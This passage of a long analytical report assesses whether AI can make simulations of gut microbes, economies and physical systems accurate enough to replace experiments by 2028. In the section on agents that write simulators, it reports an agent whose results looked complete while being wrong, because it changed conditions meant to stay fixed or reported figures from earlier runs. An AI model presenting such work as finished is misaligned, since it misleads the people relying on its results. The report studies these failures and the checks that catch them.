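This is probably the most convincing prediction of the behaviour of gut communities so far, but it was tested in laboratory vessels. Kingery reports that the researchers are now trying the combination in mice with inflamed bowels and that early results are promising. The project also still needed experiments. Ophelia Venturelli, who led it, said that many of the effects "couldn't have been predicted before we ran the experiments". One reason is that the effect of *P. copri* depended on which other species were present, and the Lotka–Volterra model has no term for an interaction among three species.

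Patient data can also guide a design. *Design and application of synthetic human gut microbial communities* (2025) describes how researchers used machine learning on 899 samples from 12 human studies to find 200 features that predict whether someone carries *C. difficile*. They then combined 37 strains that had about half of the protective features, and the mixture inhibited the bacterium. Further experiments traced the effect to strains that ferment the amino acid proline. The machine learning identified which communities tend to resist the bacterium but didn't simulate how any of them would change.

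### Foundation models trained on snapshots

The same is true of the microbiome foundation models that appeared in 2025 and 2026. Xue, Godneva and colleagues (2026) trained one of the newest, TaxoMFM, on 100,806 gut samples from 231 groups of people. Earlier models used about 13,500 to 85,000 samples. TaxoMFM learns to reconstruct a whole community from a sample with some species hidden, and its developers then fine-tune it to recognize diseases and other traits.

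Given one person with bowel cancer and one without, TaxoMFM gives the patient the higher score 95% of the time when its training data included people from the same studies, and 84% of the time on a study left out of training. For inflammatory bowel disease, the figure falls from 99% to 72%. Guessing would score 50% in each case. Part of the model's apparent skill therefore depends on having trained on people from the same study.

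Xue and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to simulation. They hid about a fifth of the species in new samples, told the model which species were present, and had it estimate the abundance of one of the hidden ones. Even for the most common quarter of species, the estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about 29, compared with about 39 for a guess based on the species alone. If data on most of a community helps so little in estimating the rest on the same day, snapshots are unlikely to be enough to predict how the community will look in a month.

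Xue and colleagues report no tasks that involve predicting how a microbiome changes over time. Training a network to do that requires many samples from each person, ideally from before and after a change of diet or drug. Collecting single samples from more people won't provide this data, though the existing models could still be a useful starting point for training on time series.

### Which gaps AI can fill from existing data

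AI can probably help most with genes whose function is unknown. Their reactions are missing from the metabolic models, and Quinn-Bohmann and colleagues suspect that these gaps contributed to their worst predictions. AI can predict the shape of a gene's protein and often suggest a likely reaction. AI agents could do this for thousands of species and rebuild the metabolic models, leaving biologists to check the reactions that matter most.

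Better analysis could also solve part of the problem of differences between strains. The AGORA2 models that Quinn-Bohmann and colleagues used combine the abilities of all known strains of a species, so a model may include the ability to digest a fibre that the patient's own strain can't. Detailed sequencing data from past studies often contain enough information to tell strains apart, and software could build a model for each. Software can't identify strains from the cheaper kind of sequencing, which reads only one gene and often can't even identify the species.

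Interactions that change with conditions are harder to simulate. Two species may compete when sugar is plentiful, but on a high-fibre diet one may feed the other, so $a_{ij}$ changes sign. Metabolic models and neural networks can both represent this, but checking them requires measuring the community under a wide enough range of conditions. *Unravelling three-way interactions between Clostridioides difficile, microbiota and the host* (2025) raises the same concern about using Lotka–Volterra models during an active infection, when much of the gut environment changes at once.

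Gut microbes also evolve, producing changes that no earlier sample contains. Suppose a species has 100 billion cells in someone's gut, a genome of 5 million letters, and one new mutation per thousand cell divisions. Each generation then produces 100 million mutations, enough to hit every letter about 20 times on average. Most do nothing useful, but a few may let the species eat something new. A simulator could perhaps estimate how often this happens, but only repeated sampling would show that it had happened in a particular patient.

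Stool samples also don't show where in the gut a microbe lived. *A. muciniphila* lives in the mucus on the gut wall, where conditions differ from those in the middle of the gut, but a stool sample mixes material from both. Fatty acid production is hard to check too, because the body and other microbes use up fatty acids so fast that stool and blood levels don't show how much the microbes made.

Ordinary sequencing also measures only each species' share of the total. If one species stays at 100 cells while another falls from 100 to 25, the first one's share rises from 50% to 80% although it hasn't grown. In the Lotka–Volterra model, doubling every population and halving every interaction strength leaves the shares unchanged, so shares alone don't determine how strong the interactions are. A neural network trained on samples with known totals could estimate missing totals, but only roughly.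 Measuring the total is better, and Gibson and colleagues did so with a routine laboratory test alongside their sequencing.

Researchers could finish a good test in people well before the end of 2028, since both probiotic trials measured their results after 12 weeks. They could register predictions for new participants, record what the participants eat, measure total bacteria, and check whether the simulator does better than guessing the usual outcome for each species.

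## Simulating economies

People, unlike gut microbes, can respond to news of a change before it happens. They buy a car early if they hear that the tax on cars is about to rise, and firms put off hiring when economists forecast a recession. A simulator of an economy therefore has to include people's guesses about the future, and sometimes their reactions to the simulator's own forecasts.

Nobody has a fixed equation for how much a household saves or when a firm hires. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of AI simulators by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives beliefs, goals and norms the role that laws of nature have in a physical simulation, but all three can change. Economic records are also short. In a test on Austria, described below, the statistical models started with 53 quarters of data, whereas FourCastNet 3 learned from about 324,000 snapshots of the weather. Statisticians also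 revise GDP figures for years, so forecasters don't know the economy's current state exactly.

### When people react to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can break down when a government bases a policy on it, because the pattern depended on what people expected under the old policies. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose in the past, whenever a household's income rose by €100, its spending rose by €90. In a slump, the government sends every household €1,000 and predicts that each will spend €900 more. But most of those past increases were pay rises that people expected to last. This payment comes only once, so a household might spend €300 and save the rest. If the government promised to repeat the payment every year, the amount households spent would change again. A neural network trained on records of the past increases would make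 the same mistake, unless those records included something like a one-off payment.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Suppose firms are used to forecasts of 2% growth and cut investment when they see a lower one, so that

$$\text{growth} = u + 0.5\,(f - 2)$$

where f is the published forecast and u is what growth would be if the forecast were the usual 2%. If u is 1% and the forecaster publishes 1%, growth will be 0.5%. The only forecast that comes true is 0%. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly firms react, and that can change as firms learn how far to trust the forecaster.

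### Equilibrium models

Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. A standard one treats all households as a single average household that plans ahead as well as possible. In a simplified version, its spending follows

$$x_t = \mathrm{E}[x_{t+1}] - (r_t - r^*)$$

Here $x_t$ is the percentage by which this year's spending is above or below normal, and $\mathrm{E}[x_{t+1}]$ is what the household expects that percentage to be next year. The interest rate after expected inflation is $r_t$, and its normal level is $r^*$. If the rate is one point above normal this year only, spending falls by 1%. If the central bank announces that the rate will stay there next year too, the household expects to spend 1% less than normal next year, so spending falls by 2% this year.

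A full model adds equations for prices, wages, investment and the central bank's decisions. The program solves for expectations that are right on average within the model, like the 0% forecast above. Random shocks, such as a jump in productivity, push the simulated economy away from normal, and the equations determine how it returns.

This design is partly an answer to the Lucas critique. A household's preferences should stay the same when policy changes, so economists can recalculate what the household does under a new policy. This works only if they have the preferences right and real people plan about as well as the simulated household. Economists also usually replace the equations with straight-line approximations around the economy's normal state, which can hide the chain reactions in a crisis. *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model* (Hommes and Poledna,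 2023) notes that the leading model of this kind did not predict the 2008 crisis.

### Agent-based models

An agent-based model simulates many separate households and firms that follow simple rules. The idea is old. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), an economist named Bergmann published one in 1974 that could fit American statistics for 1967 to 1970. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built the first one that could compete with standard models at forecasting. It has an agent for every person and business in Austria, about 8.8 million people and more than half a million firms. Each simulated quarter goes like this:

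1. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation by extending recent trends.
2. The program draws random changes in exports, imports, government spending and the rest of the euro area's economy.
3. Firms decide how much to produce and what to charge, then look for loans and workers.
4. Firms produce their goods, and customers choose sellers at random, with large and cheap firms more likely to be picked.
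5. The program updates every agent's accounts. Firms that owe more than they own go bankrupt.

A firm produces the smallest of four amounts: what it wants to produce, and what its materials, workers and machines each allow. If a bakery wants to bake 1,000 loaves and has flour for 1,200, ovens for 1,500 and staff for 800, it bakes 800. If the mill then fails and there is flour for only 500, the bakery bakes 500 and may lay off staff, who spend less in other shops. Shocks can spread through the economy this way without an equation for recessions.

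Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times from each starting point and averaged the results. They took most of its constants from official statistics, including input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. This reduces a common problem with agent-based models, which can have so many adjustable numbers that they fit almost any historical data.

The Lucas critique still applies to rules of thumb, because people may drop a rule when policy changes. Hommes and Poledna's later model of the euro area partly addresses this, because its agents re-estimate their forecasting rules every quarter and take announced government spending into account. But their other rules, such as the share of income they spend, come from past data.

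### How well these models forecast

The simplest serious competitor is an autoregressive model, AR(1), which predicts growth from a constant and the previous quarter's growth:

$$g_t = c + \varphi\, g_{t-1}$$

If c is 0.2 and φ is 0.5, growth of 1% this quarter gives a forecast of 0.7% for next quarter and 0.55% for the quarter after. A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several quantities together, so last quarter's exports can help predict GDP. A vector error-correction model (VECM) also pulls the quantities back towards their usual long-run relationships.

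Poledna and colleagues compared forecasts of Austria's GDP from 2010 to 2019. The table gives the typical error in per cent, calculated from their results. In the last two rows, the models also received the actual later figures for exports, imports and government spending.

| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
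| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| AR(1) with later figures | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.44 |
| Agent-based with later figures | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.26 |

The agent-based model's three-year error was 49% lower than the VAR's, but about the same as that of AR(1), a model with only two constants. Among the models that weren't given later figures, the VECM, which is purely statistical, had the lowest error. Even the 49% improvement wasn't statistically significant. The period contains only about three non-overlapping three-year stretches, so there were few independent tests.

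Giving AR(1) the later figures for exports, imports and government spending halved its three-year error, though part of that gain is automatic because all three are components of GDP. Switching to the agent-based model made much less difference. A more detailed simulation of Austrian households can't predict how much Germany will buy next year.

The agent-based model forecasts separate industries with varying accuracy. For real estate, its three-year error was 3.7 times the VAR's. Poledna and colleagues also used revised data, including input–output tables that appear four to five years late in Austria, so no forecaster could have made these predictions at the time.

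Hommes and Poledna tested their agent-based model of the euro area on 2005 to 2019, which includes the 2008 crisis. Its error in forecasting GDP three years ahead was 70% lower than that of an AR(1) model, but a DSGE model's was 69% lower, and neither gain was statistically significant. More impressively, the agent-based model produced a severe crisis around the worst phase of the recession, using only data from before it. The simulated crisis was milder than the real one because the model left out the worldwide slump. But Hommes and Poledna built the model long after 2008, when economists already knew that debt and falling collateral had been central to the crisis, so a warning of the next crisis would be much stronger evidence.

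A group around the Oxford economist Doyne Farmer has used AI to improve such models. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) added a housing market and more realistic households. To set seven uncertain constants for each of 38 countries, the group ran the simulator up to a million times per setting and trained neural networks to estimate which values would reproduce the real statistics. The calibrated model forecast better than AR(1) overall, and better than Poledna and colleagues' model in 33 of the 38 countries.

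This is the best evidence that AI can improve economic simulation, although the 38 countries trade with one another, so they aren't independent tests. The best-fitting version for every country also had three of the behavioural rules switched off, including the one that let firms raise prices when their own costs rose, so adding behavioural detail doesn't always improve forecasts.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) used only about 2,000 simulated workers and one input–output table per forecast. Its forecasts of Austria's annual growth were off by 1.22 percentage points on average, and by 0.42 in the five years without a crisis. The second figure is slightly lower than the error of Austria's best professional forecaster, about 0.48, but nobody knows in advance which years will be free of crises. The same program overestimated German growth by 3.7 points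 on average and French growth by 2.8, so its accuracy in one country is weak evidence that it will be accurate in another.

Central banks are adopting agent-based models cautiously. *CANVAS* (Hommes, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bank of Canada's model, one of the first that a central bank has used for projections and scenarios, and calls its forecasts "competitive" with those of a VAR and a DSGE model. According to the bank's summary of *CANVAS*, the bank relies mainly on two conventional models for its projections. The agent-based model seems most useful for questions that an AR(1) model can't answer, such as which industries would suffer if oil exports fell.

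### Populations played by language models

A language model can also play the people in a simulated economy. Researchers give it a description of someone, or an interview with them, and ask it to answer as that person would. To simulate a society, a program also stores what each agent has seen and done, and passes one agent's actions on to the others. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a well-known version in which agents keep memories, reflect on them and make plans. The researchers asked 100 people how believable the agents' answers were, but fictional characters can be believable too, so this test doesn't show whether the agents behave as real people would.

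Language models are attractive for policy analysis because they can process a description of a policy nobody has tried. Unlike a spending rule fitted to past incomes, a language model can take into account that the €1,000 comes only once, and its training data includes a lot about how people treat windfalls. If its simulated reactions are right, this approach could be AI's best answer to the Lucas critique.

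Scale is no longer the obstacle. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) comes with 500 million artificial personas, but if they all run on the same language model, they share its errors.

In the most thorough test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, because people don't always give the same answers twice. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant.

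| Method | Matches the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and so on | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Papers such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) quote a figure of 85% from the original version. This figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. In the newer results, the same measure is 87% for interviews alone and 92% for interviews with surveys. But always guessing the most common answer would score 75%, so the measure makes the simulations look better than they are. The best simulation covers about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and a real person's consistency, which is still a substantial achievement. A conventional statistical method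 did just as well, with a raw accuracy of 72.6%, but it needed other people's answers to the same question.

Newer work predicts the answers of groups instead of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of people who would have to change their answer for the prediction to match the real result. If 60% really say yes and the simulation predicts 55%, the error is 5%. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, the paper's system had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national result. On new questions, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 after seeing a few examples. General-purpose models can therefore already predict group answers well, but for many questions the national result is nearly as accurate.

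### Too little variety and too much reason

Simulated people vary less than real people. Even with interviews and surveys, the spread of answers in Park and colleagues' study was 87% of the real spread, and attitudes followed political ideology too closely. This matters in an economy because trouble often starts with unusual households. Suppose people default on their loans when their finances are at least two standard deviations worse than average. If finances follow a bell curve, 2.3% of people default. If the simulated spread is only 87% as wide, just 1.1% default, and the simulation understates a bank's losses by more than half.

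*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that agents' behaviour may become more uniform in long simulations. Results can also depend on which language model simulates the people. Rewording a question or reordering its options can change a model's answers in ways that it wouldn't change people's. Researchers can check for this by asking each question in several forms.

The results from the games are a more serious problem for economics, because players made decisions with real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. None of the simulations in Park and colleagues' main comparison predicted individual choices better than the average choice did, and interviews didn't help. The simulated players were too inclined to maximise their earnings. Critics have long made much the same complaint about the household in DSGE models.

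### Predicting the effect of a new policy

Predicting opinions is easier than predicting what a policy will do. A survey asks what someone thinks now, while a policy's effect is the difference between two situations, only one of which will happen. Researchers usually express such an effect as

$$d = \frac{\text{average with the change} - \text{average without it}}{\text{spread between people}}$$

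In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations typically produced effect sizes 4.9 times too large, measured as d, the difference between group averages divided by the spread of responses. Part of the reason is probably that the simulations underestimate the spread. They ranked the experiments in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. If that held more widely, a government could use simulations to choose which of ten letters to taxpayers to test, but not to predict how much money the best one would bring in. But five experiments are very few, and all came from published studies that the language model's training data may have covered.

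The same problem affects tests on historical events. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* also warned that agents may replay real events from their training data. A language model asked to play bankers in 2008 was trained on accounts of how the crisis ended, so a proper test must use events from after its training.

Researchers are already simulating much bigger policies. *Conditional Endorsement* cites a simulation of universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. Even if each agent reacted realistically at first, the result would also depend on how wages, rents and prices changed, and errors could build up as agents reacted to one another. No country has a lasting, nationwide basic income generous enough to live on, so researchers have little to check such a simulation against.

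### What two years could show

Recessions are too rare to provide much evidence by the end of 2028 about whether AI simulations can predict them. *Limits of Forecasting in the Face of Economic Shocks* (Soukup, 2025) examines the Czech finance ministry's forecasts from 2006 to 2024. Three major shocks hit in that period (the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine), and the forecasts became much less accurate after each. At that rate, the chance that a country has another such shock within two years is a bit more than one in four. A single correct prediction could also be luck, especially if dozens of teams publish forecasts.

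Ordinary quarters don't provide enough tests either. If one simulator really beats another 60% of the time, it takes about 100 independent forecasts to distinguish its lead from luck. Two years provide only eight quarterly forecasts per country, and forecasts for neighbouring countries aren't fully independent because their economies tend to rise and fall together.

Small policy trials are a better opportunity. Governments and researchers regularly test reminder letters, job training and cash payments on randomly chosen people. Someone could register simulated predictions for 100 such trials before they start, and have many of the results by the end of 2028. The simulations would have to predict those results more accurately than both experts and the average effect of similar earlier trials. If they did, officials could skip some pilot studies, which would count as replacing experiments.

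That still wouldn't show that anyone can simulate a whole economy. Sending €1,000 to 500 households doesn't change prices, but sending it to everyone might. To predict the national effect, a simulator could use a language model to predict how people react and an agent-based model to simulate the markets. But there would be only a handful of new national policies to test it on by 2028.

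## What AI agents, computing power and new data can add by 2028

The best reply to the sceptics is that their evidence comes from research done at human speed, and AI now does much of the research itself. People who relied on past rates of progress have already underestimated AI in mathematics. In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of the proofs in one of his papers and verify them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that within five years AI would be finding the proofs itself.

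Mathematics may be unusually easy to speed up, though, because a computer can check a proof. An AI can try thousands of wrong proofs, using only computing time. A computer can also check whether a program solves the heat equation correctly. But finding out whether the equation describes a particular copper rod requires measuring the rod's temperature. So AI could plausibly speed up the writing and verification of simulators enormously, but their validation much less.

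### Agents that write simulators

*CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on writing solvers for 80 problems, mostly in fluid flow. Each agent had between 30 minutes and two hours, eight processor cores and permission to use existing open-source software. For 24 problems, the agent was given the exact case its program would have to solve. The other 56 required a reusable program, which the researchers ran on cases the agent had not seen. For steady heat conduction, the unseen cases differed in shape, conductivity, heat sources and boundary conditions.

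A program got full marks on a case if its error was at most 5%, and none if the error was 10% or more. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model tested, scored 100 out of 100 on the fixed problems but only 42 on the unseen cases. Even on the 22 tasks where its program was perfect on every case it had seen, it averaged 67 on the unseen ones. In most of the unseen cases that scored zero, the program ran normally and produced output in the right format, but its error was too large.

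The conditions were harsh. The example outputs contained random numbers, so the agents had no correct answers to compare theirs with, and some of the unseen cases may have been harder. The agents also had little time, and one smaller model, on its highest reasoning setting, failed to submit anything for 17 tasks. An agent with a week and some reference solutions would probably do much better. But newer models alone weren't clearly closing the gap. On the 56 reusable programs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol both scored 50.

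Better checking seems to help more than a newer model does. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, gave an agent 30 tasks about wind around buildings, such as comparing three simulations that should differ only in how rough the ground is. The agent's results looked complete on 28 tasks, but its numbers earned credit on only 6. An agent may change a condition that was supposed to stay fixed, or report figures left over from an earlier run.

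The researchers then ran the same model inside a program that reads the task's requirements, records which run produced each file and recalculates results before accepting them. The number of tasks with numerical credit rose from 6 to 17, and the agent needed about a fifth fewer steps, but only 3 tasks earned a full score.

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes an AI checker that tests, before a simulation runs, whether the problem has a unique, stable solution and whether the chosen method approaches that solution as the grid gets finer. For the copper rod, such a checker should reject one-second time steps. If a design fails, another agent redoes it, up to three times. After the run, the checker looks for physically impossible results and tries to calculate an upper limit on the error.

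According to the abstract, the checker cut silent failures, meaning plausible but wrong answers, from 42% to 1.5%. The 1.5% was measured on 134 cases, but the 42% comes from 12 problems that Yang also used to design the checks. A better test used 72 problems from 12 outside scientists, who had already solved them by other means. The success rate on these problems rose from 53% to 89%, and on the 24 hardest it rose from 29% to 79%. Yang is the paper's only author and works for a company in this business, so a replication would be valuable. Still, the improvement is in the same direction as the urban wind results.

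Yang reports that the system took 25 minutes to set up a simulation of methane ignition, compared with an expert's estimate of five and a half days. The system's predictions differed from laboratory measurements by 6.3% on average, and the expert's by 3.8%. Across 12 fields, the median setup was 480 times faster, although the experts estimated their own times. Running the simulations took about as long as before.

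By 2028, agents could therefore remove most of the human labour from routine simulation. They could also run the fair comparisons with conventional solvers that McGreivy found missing from many papers. But the checker's error limits hold only if the problem description is correct, and in Yang's system another AI writes that description. If the description leaves out the heat the rod loses to the air, a program can pass every mathematical check and still give the wrong temperature.

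### What the new mathematics changes

Some of AI's biggest mathematical results in 2026 concern calculations and equations that simulators use, but they mostly don't make simulators faster.

In October and November, OpenAI published AI-generated proofs that multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ operations and that no method can do better, as Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains. The ordinary method takes about $n^3$. But an exponent describes only how the work grows with n. If the new method takes $C\,n^{9/4}$ operations, it beats the ordinary one when

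$$C\,n^{9/4} < n^3, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > C^{4/3}$$

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit version of the method and calls it "galactic" because constants like C are enormous. If C were a billion, each matrix would need more than a trillion rows and would have over 10²⁴ entries, far more than all the world's computers can store.

Solvers also rarely need to multiply full matrices. Each point of the copper rod depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so each row of its matrix has at most three nonzero entries, and one time step takes about 3n multiplications. Neural networks do multiply full matrices, but these usually have thousands of rows, far too few for the new method to save time. Practical gains come from arranging ordinary multiplication better on a particular chip. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI that improves programs,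 made one such routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

Linear programming finds the best mix of quantities within given limits, and flux balance analysis applies it to a microbe's reactions. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes OpenAI's solutions to what had been the two big open problems in optimization. One is an algorithm whose number of steps is guaranteed to stay manageable however many digits the inputs have. This guarantee covers the worst case, but existing programs already solve most practical cases quickly.

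The other result concerns the simplex method, a popular way to solve linear programs that works very well. The possible solutions of a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that the conjecture that such a path can always be reasonably short is false. Engineers will keep using the simplex method because the shapes they work with rarely require such long paths. Similarly, Fortnow says a new theoretical algorithm for logic problems "will never beat" the method that people already use.

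The Navier–Stokes equations look more relevant, since they describe how air and water flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the proof and that it passed a computer check. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) has since given a shorter proof of the same result.

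The proof relies on an outside force designed to produce the breakdown. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the problem without such a force is still open and that three mathematicians have shown that OpenAI's method can't solve it.

The proof changes "not much" for engineering, according to Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence and spoke to Kovac in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*. Engineers already treat the equations as an approximation with a limited range. Real fluids are made of molecules, so the equations stop applying long before any speed becomes infinite. The proof also doesn't let anyone use a coarser grid.

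Beroz says developing a new airliner can take a decade and cost $30 billion, and that roughly half the time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind tunnels because the software is so poor. A better turbulence model could therefore be worth billions of dollars for each new design. If 10,000 agents worked on one, they could check their candidates against very detailed simulations, which is a better reason for optimism than the proof itself, though this would work only for flows small and slow enough to simulate in full.

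### Faster computers and shorter numbers

Ten times more computing power buys surprisingly little detail. If halving the spacing takes 16 times the work, a tenfold gain makes the grid only

$$10^{1/4} \approx 1.8$$

times finer. Global atmosphere models do slightly better, at about 2.2 times, because modellers usually leave the vertical layers alone. The German model ICON could go from a 1.25 km grid to about 0.6 km at the same speed. Or it could keep its grid and simulate a century in 25 days instead of eight months, which would probably be more useful.

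Public supercomputers may not provide even a tenfold increase in computing power by 2028. Under schedules announced in 2025, Doudna in California was due in late 2026 and Blue Lion near Munich in 2027. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee planned to receive Discovery, the successor to its Frontier machine, in 2028 and open it to users in 2029. Discovery's original specification was for three to five times Frontier's performance, which would make a three-dimensional grid 1.3 to 1.5 times finer.

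Chip makers now also design mainly for AI, which works well with short, imprecise numbers. Conventional solvers usually use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits. NVIDIA's B300 chip of 2025 is much faster with short numbers than its H100 chip of 2022, but it can do little more than one trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with up to 67 trillion for the H100.

Storing numbers with too few digits can ruin a simulation that advances in small steps. A common 16-bit format keeps about three significant digits, and near 50 the values it can store are about 0.03 apart. Suppose a point on the rod is at 50 °C and should warm by 0.01 °C in each step. The computer rounds the result back to 50 every time, so the point is still at 50 °C after a million steps.

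One workaround is to calculate the small changes with short numbers and add them to a total stored with more digits. Another is to split each long number into pieces, much as someone can work out 47 × 36 from one-digit products:

$$47\times 36 = 40\times30 + 40\times6 + 7\times30 + 7\times6$$

If each number must be split into seven pieces, one multiplication becomes as many as 49. That can be worthwhile on a chip that handles short numbers hundreds or thousands of times faster than long ones. But splitting works best for large matrix multiplications, whereas grid-based solvers often spend most of their time moving numbers in and out of memory. AMD still builds 64-bit hardware into the chips it designs for machines like Discovery.

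This trend favours surrogates. A network with a 1% error loses little accuracy by computing with only three digits, so it can use the fast, low-precision part of the chip. If surrogates become ten times faster while solvers barely speed up, a surrogate will need fewer runs to make up for the computing time spent creating it, even if its accuracy doesn't improve.

### Robots can run more experiments, but cells still need time to grow

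King uses "self-driving laboratory" to mean one that chooses, runs and analyses experiments within a fixed field, then uses the results to choose the next ones. King's group built Adam, an early robot scientist that generated hypotheses about which yeast genes were responsible for particular reactions and tested them by growing the yeast. In 2009 the group reported that Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day and measure each culture about every half hour, though each experiment still took up to five days.

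Robots are good at experiments with many small, similar samples and a quick measurement, such as cloudiness, colour or a microscope image. They can also prepare samples for slower measurements, such as counting RNA. King thinks machines can already automate the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is integrating those parts.

More robots mean more experiments per round, but not faster rounds. If each round needs the results of the previous one, the total time is

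$$T = R\,(t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{wait}})$$

where R is the number of rounds. With five-day experiments, a thousand done at once take five days, while a thousand done one after another take almost 14 years. AI can cut the deciding time to almost nothing and plan better batches, so it needs fewer rounds. It can also sometimes work around a slow experiment with a faster one. But some waits are part of what people want to know, such as whether a probiotic still lives in the gut after three months.

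The table shows how many rounds fit between early December 2026 and the end of 2028 if each starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| Kind of round | Rough length | Rounds by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast growth experiment | 5 days | 150 |
| Probiotic trial in people | 12 weeks | 9 |
| Test batch of an advanced chip | 3 months | 8 |
| Winter in one hemisphere | 1 year | 2 |
| US business cycle | 6 years | less than 1 |

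A small number of rounds doesn't always prevent success, because fabs can overlap their batches and weather models can learn from decades of past winters. It matters most for a system that is both slow and new, such as a drug that has never been given to a person.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest public programme in this area is the US Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The Department of Energy, which leads it, has set 26 challenges in areas such as fusion, microelectronics, materials and autonomous laboratories. For nuclear power, it wants AI to cut operating costs by more than half and reactor deployment time by at least half.

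The Genesis Mission is well funded, with contributions from several federal agencies (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 18 more awards, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

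These figures measure spending and activity, not whether any simulator has become more accurate or replaced a test. Most of the projects are only months old, so it would be early to expect either. The targets are also a poor match for the forecast, because the decade for doubling productivity ends in 2035 and a reactor programme can hit its targets through faster paperwork, without better physics.

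Darío Gil, the official in charge, disputes reports that the department is diverting other research money to Genesis. If the reports are right and some of that money would have paid for measurements, the programme could speed up the calculations but slow the collection of data to check them.

### How far each obstacle can move

If AI speeds up each part of a project by a different factor, the whole project speeds up by

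$$\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of time that part i takes now and $s_i$ is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose that building a validated simulator takes 40% of the time for writing and setup, 20% for computing and 40% for measurements. If setup becomes 100 times faster and computing 10 times faster, the project speeds up only 2.4-fold. If AI also makes half the measurements unnecessary, the figure is 4.5. But if the measurements already exist and the remaining time divides two to one between setup and computing, it is 25.

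So the reply to the sceptics is strong for systems that already have plenty of records, such as weather, but weak for those whose data someone still has to collect. The table ranks the obstacles from easiest to hardest to overcome, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Obstacle | Plausible change by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Human work of writing and setting up simulators | 100-fold less for routine problems |
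| Mistakes in solving known equations | automated checks catch most of them |
| Computing power | up to tenfold, and more for surrogates that use short numbers |
| Missing data from quick experiments | several times more, mostly from robots |
| Unknown mechanisms, as in cells | progress on narrow questions |
| Missing data from slow experiments | two to nine more rounds |
| Rare events, such as recessions | one or two more examples at best |

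Progress on unknown mechanisms is the hardest to predict. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that existing data often contain the answer, an AI much better than today's could uncover these mechanisms nearly as fast as the mathematics advanced in 2026. Otherwise, progress will have to wait for new experiments.
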